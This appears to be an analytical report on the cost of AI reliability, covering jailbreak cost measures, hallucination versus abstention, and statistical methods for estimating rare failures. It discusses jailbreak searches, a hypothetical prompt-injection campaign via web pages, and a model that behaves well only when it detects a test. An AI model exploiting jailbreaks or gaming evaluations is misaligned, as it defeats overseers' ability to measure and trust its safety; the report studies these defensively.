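The most expensive model to break costs at least 240 times as much as the cheapest, a difference of about 2.4 factors of ten. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound because the researchers found no jailbreaks, so the true cost could be far higher. The figure applies only to this kind of search, which left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Such attacks might break the two stronger models for less.

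For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker's experience can therefore cancel out more than a tenfold gain in protection. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its prices assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

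Timm and colleagues say the strongest safeguards appear to result from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Like AISI's times, this describes what the defenders achieved much better than it describes the resources they used.

### Tenfold cuts in rate or tenfold rises in cost

If a defence makes every request ten times as hard to jailbreak, the chance of success per attempt falls to a tenth and the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, so the two measures agree. They diverge when a defence only blocks the requests that were easiest to jailbreak, when attackers learn from their failures, or when they can reuse a successful attack.

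The rate is the better measure when harm adds up over many separate cases. Suppose a criminal plants the same hidden instructions on web pages that a million people's AI assistants will read. A success rate of 1% means 10,000 victims, and 0.1% means 1,000, for the same effort by the criminal. Rates are also easier to measure repeatedly, because a developer can rerun a fixed set of attacks, while a search by experts takes hours and yields a single number. The developer can then check whether the latest tenfold reduction cost more than the one before.

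The attacker's effort matters more when one success is enough. A low average success rate gives little protection if somebody has already found an attack that works reliably. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

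Measuring the attacker's cost also captures defences that leave the success rate per attempt unchanged. Suppose a developer closes any account after 100 suspicious attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 100 accounts for one success, which makes the attack more expensive and easier to notice.

This measure is weak because the cost of an attack can fall suddenly. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find, that works out to about 25 seconds of expert time per person. Attackers can also switch models. Raising the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol from $14,000 to $140,000 does little to prevent a crime that Grok 4.5 could assist with for $58. The defender may also have to spend more than ten times as much to make an attack ten times as expensive, as with the adversarially trained classifiers of Howe and colleagues.

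Some measures combine success rate with attacker effort. Anthropic counts serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and the inverse of that rate is the average number of queries needed to find one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score in which a successful attack counts for less the more queries it took. But a defence that fails quickly on a few requests can get the same score as one that fails slowly on many, although the first needs a few specific repairs and the second needs strengthening throughout. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend reporting results at several levels of attacker effort. With success rates at 1, 100 and 10,000 attempts, a developer could see which of the two problems a model has, and whether the last round of spending made successful attacks rarer or only slower.

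## Hallucination: knowing more or declining to answer

A model can give fewer false answers by knowing more, or by declining more of the questions it can't answer. Knowing more usually takes a larger model or longer training. Declining takes hardly any extra computing, but a model that often declines will also withhold some answers that would have been right.

### Wrong answers as a share of what

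AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures both. The current version has 3,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis asks each question once and gives the model no tools such as web search. The model can answer correctly, wrongly or only in part, or it can decline. The benchmark's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

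H = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so H measures how often a model is wrong when it fails to give the right answer. Users who want to know how often they will get a false answer need the wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is

W = H·(1 − A)

where A is the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly. W also follows from the benchmark's net score, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. The table combines the benchmark's page with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). All counts are per 100 questions.

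| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate is about 17 times Argon's, but it gives only about 11 times as many wrong answers. The ratios differ because Fable lacks the right answer to 32 questions in 100, while Argon lacks it for 52.

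Argon gives fewer wrong answers than Fable because it declines more often when it lacks the right answer. This lowers its wrong answers 17-fold, while having the right answer less often raises them 1.6-fold. If Fable declined as readily as Argon when it lacked the right answer, it would give about 1.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than Argon does. If Argon guessed as readily as Fable, it would give about 36.

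Argon also gives 20 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. It withholds some of those answers and doesn't know others, and only a test that forced it to guess could separate the two. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers, and both models score 46. Argon is therefore better for someone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

The rate also depends heavily on the questions. A month earlier, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for the same model, or about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate fell almost fourfold, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions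 may explain part of this difference. When a model makes few real mistakes, errors in the answer key cause a larger share of its wrong marks, so correcting the key lowers its rate by a larger factor.

### What declining costs

Google's models show how the price of caution can rise. These are the results on the older questions, per 100:

| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 |
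| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 |

In figures from Artificial Analysis, the step to Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly halved the wrong answers, with one fewer correct answer. The step to Argon cut wrong answers by nearly a factor of three, with five fewer correct answers. Cutting wrong answers by a factor of ten would mean losing about 4 correct answers at the first step's rate and about 11 at the second's.

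Because of rounding, the loss of one correct answer could really be close to zero or close to two. Argon is also a much more capable model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be able to answer more questions correctly and lose more than five correct answers by declining. Still, we would expect the number of right answers lost for each false one prevented to rise. Suppose a model attaches an accurate probability of being right to each answer, and declines whenever that probability is below a threshold t. Just below the threshold, a share t of the answers would have been right, so raising the threshold a little loses t/(1 − t) right answers for each false one it prevents. That is 1 right answer at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

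What a whole factor of ten costs depends on how the probabilities are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results per 100 questions are:

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 68% | 27 | 5 | 68 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 97% | 3.1 | 0.05 | 97 |

The first tenfold cut in the hallucination rate eliminates nearly half of the model's right answers, and each later one removes about two thirds of those that are left, so the model is almost useless by the third.

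Suppose instead that 60 of the model's answers each have a 99.9% chance of being right, and the other 40 each have a 5% chance. Declining those 40 cuts the expected number of wrong answers from about 38 to 0.06, more than 600-fold, and loses only two right answers. Raising the confidence threshold after that doesn't help, because the model is equally confident in all the remaining answers. Abstention therefore sacrifices few right answers only while the model can clearly separate the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

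W can also have a floor. If a model answers 1 question in 100 wrongly, with as much confidence as in its most reliable answers, no confidence threshold can filter out those errors and keep the reliable answers, so W stays at 1%. Majority voting has a similar limit, because it can't correct an error when the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an older listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would score 0%. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

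### What knowledge costs

A model's size is closely related to how much it knows, but has little to do with how cautiously it answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) says that factual recall correlates closely with model size, and took Gemini 3 Pro's high score as a hint that it was much larger than its competitors. At the benchmark's release, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly. But Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, got a better net score than versions of the larger Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

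Comparing two OpenAI models shows how much knowing more and declining to answer have each contributed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Ten months later, on the older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers per 100. The share of questions without a right answer fell by a factor of 1.6, and so did the hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly. Together, these changes cut wrong answers (W) by a factor of 2.6, well short of ten.

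If OpenAI had relied only on increasing the model's knowledge, cutting GPT-5's rate of wrong answers tenfold would have required an accuracy of about 94%. The same cut for Fable 5.1 would require almost 97% if it kept guessing as often as it does now.

The most controlled measurement of what it takes to give a model knowledge is in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models of about 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. The training data was a database of facts in three parts, such as a person, the relation "date of birth" and the date. After training, they gave each model the first two parts and asked for the third. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched nothing the training data gave for that pair.

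Larger models and longer training both lowered the hallucination rate. But a model had to be about ten times as large as the usual rule for dividing computing between model size and data recommends before it was wrong on 5% or less of the facts it had been trained on. It also needed at least 20 passes through the data to approach its lowest rate, whereas language models at the time usually made one or a few. The largest model had about 250 parameters for each fact in the smallest dataset and still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time.

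Each fact appeared only once per pass and in one form, while ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many wordings. The factor of ten therefore shouldn't be applied directly to commercial models. It is more informative about rare facts, which ordinary text also states only once or twice.

Several of the cheaper improvements had a price of their own:

- Having the model always pick its most probable answer lowered the largest model's rate from about 5% to 1.5%. But many questions had several right answers, such as the authors of a paper, and the model then named fewer of them.
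- Many passes through the data eventually made the models worse on facts they hadn't seen. No model got below 50% on those.
- Adding more facts to the training data raised the rate for a model of a given size, because it had more to memorise.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise the models' hallucinations. Larger detectors worked better, but hallucinations from larger models were harder to detect. A model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, but if this finding holds for current systems, the remaining mistakes are harder to detect and so harder to avoid by declining to answer.

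A model's accuracy on a fact depends about as much on how often the fact occurs in the training text as on the model's size. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with around 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with around 10,000. The error rate therefore fell by less than half across a thousandfold increase in relevant documents. Some of this difference may arise because the questions differ, and those about popular subjects may be easier in other ways.

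An invented example shows why making a model larger can reduce missing answers so little. Suppose facts are grouped by popularity, and each group contains ten times as many facts as the one before, each asked about a tenth as often. Every group then accounts for the same share of people's questions, say 10%. If the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, a model ten times as large can store one more group. A model that lacks 30% of the answers would lack 20% after one tenfold increase in size and 10% after a second. These are large gains for users, but the model has to grow a hundredfold to cut missing answers threefold.

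### The argument from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a reason to expect a floor in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider a model that has only learned to imitate text, before any training to be helpful or cautious. The argument has four premises:

1. Some facts are arbitrary. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.
2. The training text is a random sample of statements from the same source the model imitates.
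3. There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. A person has one birthday and 364 or 365 wrong ones.
4. The model is calibrated, which here means that statements it produces with a given probability are, taken as a group, about as common in the real source.

The first step is to estimate how much the model hasn't seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays come up only once. If we remove one mention at random and treat it as the next to arrive, that person's birthday will be missing from the remaining text exactly when the mention is one of those 200. The chance that the next mention will be of a new person's birthday is therefore about 20%.

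The model must also produce birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time (the fourth premise). It can't tell which unseen birthdays are true (the first), and nearly all the candidates are false (the third), so about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be false. More precisely, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when there is a lot of text.

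More text lowers this limit. Rare facts turn up in text the way rare faults turn up in software tests, so the limit can fall as a power law in the amount of text. But a developer can run out of text long before reaching the target.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The paper compares producing an answer with the simpler task of deciding whether a proposed answer is valid. Any model that produces answers can also do the simpler task, by accepting answers to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when producing answers is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task, again minus terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of true to false answers. The result applies to more than arbitrary facts. For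 example, a model that can't count letters reliably will misjudge proposed counts, so it must also produce wrong ones.

### Declining escapes the limit

The fourth premise is the weak point, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that outputs "I don't know" wherever it would have produced an unseen birthday no longer imitates its source, so it isn't calibrated in the required sense and the limit doesn't apply. Their example is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it declines everything else.

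Current results agree with them. Gemini 4 Argon fails to give the right answer to 52 questions in 100, but gives a wrong one to only about 2. For a finished product, the facts that appear only once in training limit what the model can know from that training, and therefore how low the sum of wrong and declined answers can go. They don't determine how the model divides that sum between the two.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models still guess so much because of the way developers test them. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Artificial Analysis makes the same criticism of most major tests. Kalai and colleagues propose that every test state a confidence target, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points,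 matching the exchange rate derived above, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. With that penalty, Carbon beats Argon by 8 points. Argon comes out ahead once the penalty reaches about 4 points, which corresponds to a target of 80%. Better scoring would remove a reason to guess, but a model would still need to recognise which of its answers are doubtful, and this may get harder as its knowledge improves.

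### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that a language model is a computer program that gives some answer to every input in finite time. They define the truth as a function that a computer can also calculate and that gives the correct answer to each input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from that function's on even one input.

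The proof numbers all the models M1, M2, M3 and so on, and all the questions Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on. For each question Qi, it defines the correct answer as one that none of the first i models gives. M1 is then wrong on every question, M2 on every question from the second onwards, and M1,000 on every question from the thousandth onwards. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, however much data its developer used.

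The proof is sound, but it gives little reason to expect a floor on the hallucination rate in practice. It chooses the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the facts of medicine or law are arranged that way. Its definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer, so a model that declined every question it couldn't answer would still be hallucinating.

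Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but point out that these can be inputs that people almost never type. They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with enough training data of high enough quality.

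A lookup table shows how both results can be true. Suppose only 1 question in 10,000 is longer than 50 words. There are finitely many questions of up to 50 words, so a finite table could hold the right answer to each. A program with this table could fail on all of the infinitely many longer questions and still have a failure rate of 0.01%. Doubling the maximum length the table covers would lower the rate further.

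With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, however, the table would need about 10^200 entries. The reply shows that computability does not prevent a hallucination rate of zero, but not what resources reaching zero would take. A real model reaches low rates only by generalising from the questions it has seen, which doesn't work for arbitrary facts.

### Search and source checking

Looking facts up avoids much of this. A model that can search can find a birthday that appears on a single web page, so it doesn't need to store the date in its parameters. Hron and colleagues suggest that retrieval may be more efficient than training models large enough to memorise everything.

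In OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 90% with web search. The share it failed to answer correctly fell from 62% to 10%, a factor of six. The smaller GPT-4o mini reached 88% with search, so search removed most of the larger model's advantage. SimpleQA favours search, though, because its questions have short answers that are already on the web.

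Search replaces a one-time cost with a cost on every query, and it still requires some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of "MCP", which to a programmer clearly means Model Context Protocol. A model without that knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. The model must also recognise when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues think that models with little knowledge but good judgement of their own limits may suit this kind of work, since they can pass on the questions they can't answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku was one such model. Training a model to decline can therefore also help it search, because it can look up questions it would otherwise have declined.

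A developer can also check answers against their sources before users see them. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false answers and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. Applied to Fable 5.1's results, it would cut wrong answers from 22 to 2.2 per 100 questions and lose 1.4 correct ones. As with classifiers, a second checker helps as much as the first only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two checkers that read the same mistaken web page will both approve the false answer. If 0.5% of answers rest on such pages, no amount of spending on checking can bring the failure rate below 0.5%.

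Checking against sources also changes what counts as a failure. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Harvey, models write memos and other documents from a set of case files. A checking model flags claims that contradict the files, cite something the files don't contain or have no basis in them. A second checking model reviews each flagged claim and can reject the flag. The check ignores citations of statutes and earlier cases, so a memo can pass it and still get the law wrong.

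A single material hallucination reduces a document's score to zero in this test, so longer documents are more likely to score zero. If a memo makes 200 factual claims and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, 18% of memos will contain at least one false claim. To cut that to 1.8%, the developer needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per claim, a tenth of the rate that would already look excellent on a test of single questions.

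## The lowest failure rate a test can show

A developer who has cut a model's false claims to 1 in 10,000 must also pay to show that they are that rare. This requires checking about 30,000 claims without finding an error. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many checks, so the cost of direct testing follows a power law with b = 1, even if each tenfold reduction costs the same to achieve.

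If a model fails on a share r of cases, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − r)^n, or about exp(−rn). If it passes them all, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit on r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to show | Tests without a failure | Cost at 1 cent per test |
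|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |

Suppose each tenfold cut in the failure rate costs $1 million. Testing enough to show a rate of 1 in 10 million costs another $300,000, and testing enough to show 1 in 100 million costs another $3 million, so from that point on the developer spends more on showing each improvement than on making it.

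A model's failure rate has to be much lower than 1 in 1,000 for it to reliably pass 3,000 tests in a row. A model that fails on 1 in 2,000 cases passes them all only 22% of the time, and the rate has to be about 1 in 28,000 for a 90% chance of passing. A model can pass reliably with a higher failure rate if the test is longer and allows some failures. Ten failures in 17,000 tests also put the rate below 0.1%, and a model that fails on 1 in 2,500 cases would have ten or fewer about nine times out of ten. A developer can therefore spend less on training by spending more on testing.

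Published failure rates of zero often come from small tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did not show one kind of misbehaviour in any of 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

### When the grader is wrong more often than the model

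The rule of three assumes a perfect grader. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of cases, and an automatic grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. In a million tests, it flags about 100 real failures and 1,000 good answers, so the measured rate is 0.11%. If the developer cuts the true rate tenfold, the grader flags about 1,010 answers instead of 1,100, a drop of 8%, which is barely more than chance could produce.

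Subtracting the false alarms works only if the developer knows their rate very precisely. To measure that rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read about 380,000 good answers, which would take 19,000 hours at three minutes each. They could instead read the 1,100 flagged answers in 55 hours and remove the false alarms directly.

But the reading also grows tenfold each time the failure rate to be shown falls by a factor of ten. Showing a rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million tests, which produce about 3,000 false alarms and 150 hours of reading. Showing 1 in a billion takes 150,000 hours of reading, or about 75 years of full-time work. Readers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the measured rate can't fall below 1 in 100,000. Adding a second reader whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's would lower that limit to 1 in 10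 million.

Failures that the grader misses are harder to measure, because they are among the answers nobody reads. The rule of three applies to them too, but the test takes human labour instead of computing. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged answers are failures, people have to read 30,000 of them and find none, which takes 1,500 hours. For 1 in a million, it takes 150,000 hours.

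### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system meeting their flight-control standard, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for the first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because it requires more than one failure. They add that testers also have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

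A developer can run a language model on thousands of chips at once, so the limit on testing is usually money rather than time. But Butler and Finelli's remark about checking outputs applies even more to language models. Testers can check a flight computer's output against a specification, while a chatbot's grader has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a system's record allows us to expect of its future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ hours of faultless operation will run for another t hours without failing is

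t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who concludes after only 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of running for a million must have been almost that confident before the test, so the test adds very little.

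A developer's track record could justify such a belief, but only weakly. If n earlier products all met the standard, and we had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row therefore give a 90% chance, and only if the new product resembles the old ones. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so an AI developer has to pay for the test again after each round of training.

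Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is a natural standard for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate itself to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Waymo's cars have driven 220 million driverless miles, which is far more than 4 million but still short of 275 million.

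Strigini (2025), defending Kalra and Paddock's argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. But car companies update their software and move into new cities, and AI developers replace their models every few months. A developer who needs 3 billion tests may not finish them before the model is obsolete.

### Forecasting from near misses

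A test that records only pass or fail throws away information. If a model refuses a request, it may have been about to answer it, or it may have had practically no chance of answering. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that haven't occurred yet. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use.
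2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the score that only 1 query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert it back into a probability.

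The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century. It implies that the worst of n queries has an elicitation probability of about exp(−K·n^(−c)), where the fit supplies K and c. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million, or 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. This forecast depends on the measured probabilities and could not be made from a record of 1,000 refusals alone.

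Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the unwanted behaviour was writing one particular sentence, because the probability of that can be calculated without generating any answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the behaviour.

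The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 factors of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 factors of ten on average. Many of these misses were probably on probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

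A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. The researchers counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance, and their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But they had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Forecasting reduces the number of queries a developer needs, but the developer still has to generate many answers to each one to measure a small probability.

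None of the forecasts extended more than a factor of 1,000 beyond the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more dependable by training agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, so that their performance on a small set of new tasks predicts their worst case in a larger set.

### Making the failure common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to test under conditions where the failure happens often, then calculate how rare it is normally. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1 in a million real queries, and a tester raises its share to 1 in 100. Each failure on such an input counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the tester knows how much more common each input has become.

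*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ordinary testing with a method that doesn't need to find any failures. Wu and Hilton asked how often three very small models would output a particular token in response to random text. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these rates from 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary testing to find most of the tokens even once.

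The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, much as the GCG attack does. The alternative method recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs and split each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real cases into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token.

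Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than ordinary testing. But importance sampling can fail completely if the search finds no input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input into a code. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but the chance of getting that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

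In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirm that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. Nine stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance make a 1 in a billion event, and a tester can measure each stage with few samples. This method was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better, since its errors were mostly overestimates.

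These experiments concern single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They shifted a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

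They also found that an accurate estimate of the failure rate for one query is a poor guide to the rate for similar queries. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. A developer therefore has to estimate the rate for many wordings, which uses up much of the saving.

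### Running the fine-tuning backwards

Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the effect of safety training. They measure how fine-tuning changed the probabilities that a model assigns to each next token, then subtract that change several times over. In their main example, a model had learned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. After the reversal, 124 of 1,024 answers contained the insecure comparison.

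On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate falls roughly along a straight line as the reversal gets weaker. The token probabilities of the 124 failures give the slope of that line, so a single batch is enough to extend it to the real model. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 graded answers were enough for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct testing can take hundreds of thousands. If 1,000 answers were also enough at lower rates, showing another factor of ten would take almost no extra testing. But the line would have to stay straight further, and nobody has checked whether it does.

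Grading fewer answers also leaves fewer flags for people to check. They need to check them because importance sampling gives a good answer that the grader wrongly flags a weight of about 1. A real failure in the reversed model might get a weight of only 1/12,000, because it is 12,000 times rarer in the real model. One false alarm among 1,024 answers would therefore raise the estimate to about 0.1%, a hundred times a true rate of 0.001%. Reading all 125 flagged answers takes about six hours.

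*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It generates many answers at once and shifts computation to the unfinished ones that seem likely to end in failure, so it needs a way to recognise them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure, but before the first token, that probability is the number the tester is trying to find.

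### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 100 million ordinary messages, but also whenever a message contains a certain rare phrase, which happens once in 100,000 messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. If the chatbot passes on all of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is correct because the true rate is below it, though 30 times lower. A forecast based on the same sample can reflect only the ordinary messages, so even if it is exactly right about those, its estimate of the overall failure rate is a thousand times too low.

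| Method | Assumption | How an unseen kind of failure breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | The tests are a random sample of real use | It occurs only in situations the tests leave out |
| Forecast from the highest scores | The worst queries in use continue the pattern of the worst in the sample | It has a separate cause, so the sampled scores contain no trace of it |
| Importance sampling | The search or the altered model produces every important kind of failure | It never turns up, so it adds nothing to the estimate |
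| Recombined activations | The two parts vary independently | It depends on a combination that the parts don't reveal separately |
| Reversed fine-tuning | The failure rate keeps following the line, and the reversed model fails in the same ways | Fine-tuning didn't affect it, so the reversal doesn't make it more common |

Reichherzer and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. When the model wrote whole functions instead of one line of code, it could fail in several ways, and the reversed model didn't always reproduce them all. Importance sampling's estimates were then sometimes far off, while extending the fitted line avoided the largest errors.

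All of these methods would fail on a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, if the test inputs looked like tests. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a source so broad that any input the model might get in use has at least a tiny chance of appearing, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined so strictly that nothing the model did by accident could qualify. Otherwise, harmless accidents would hide the rare deliberate failure, just as false alarms hide a low failure rate.

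## Choosing a failure rate for deployment

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them sent ten queries a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 12,000 failures a week. A hospital that sends the same model 12,000 queries a week would see one failure about every 19 months. The hospital may well be satisfied with that rate, but OpenAI still has a strong reason to pay for another tenfold reduction. A deployment target, the highest failure rate at which a developer or regulator will allow a system into use, should therefore depend on how much people will use the system and how much harm each failure does.

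### The best target on each cost curve

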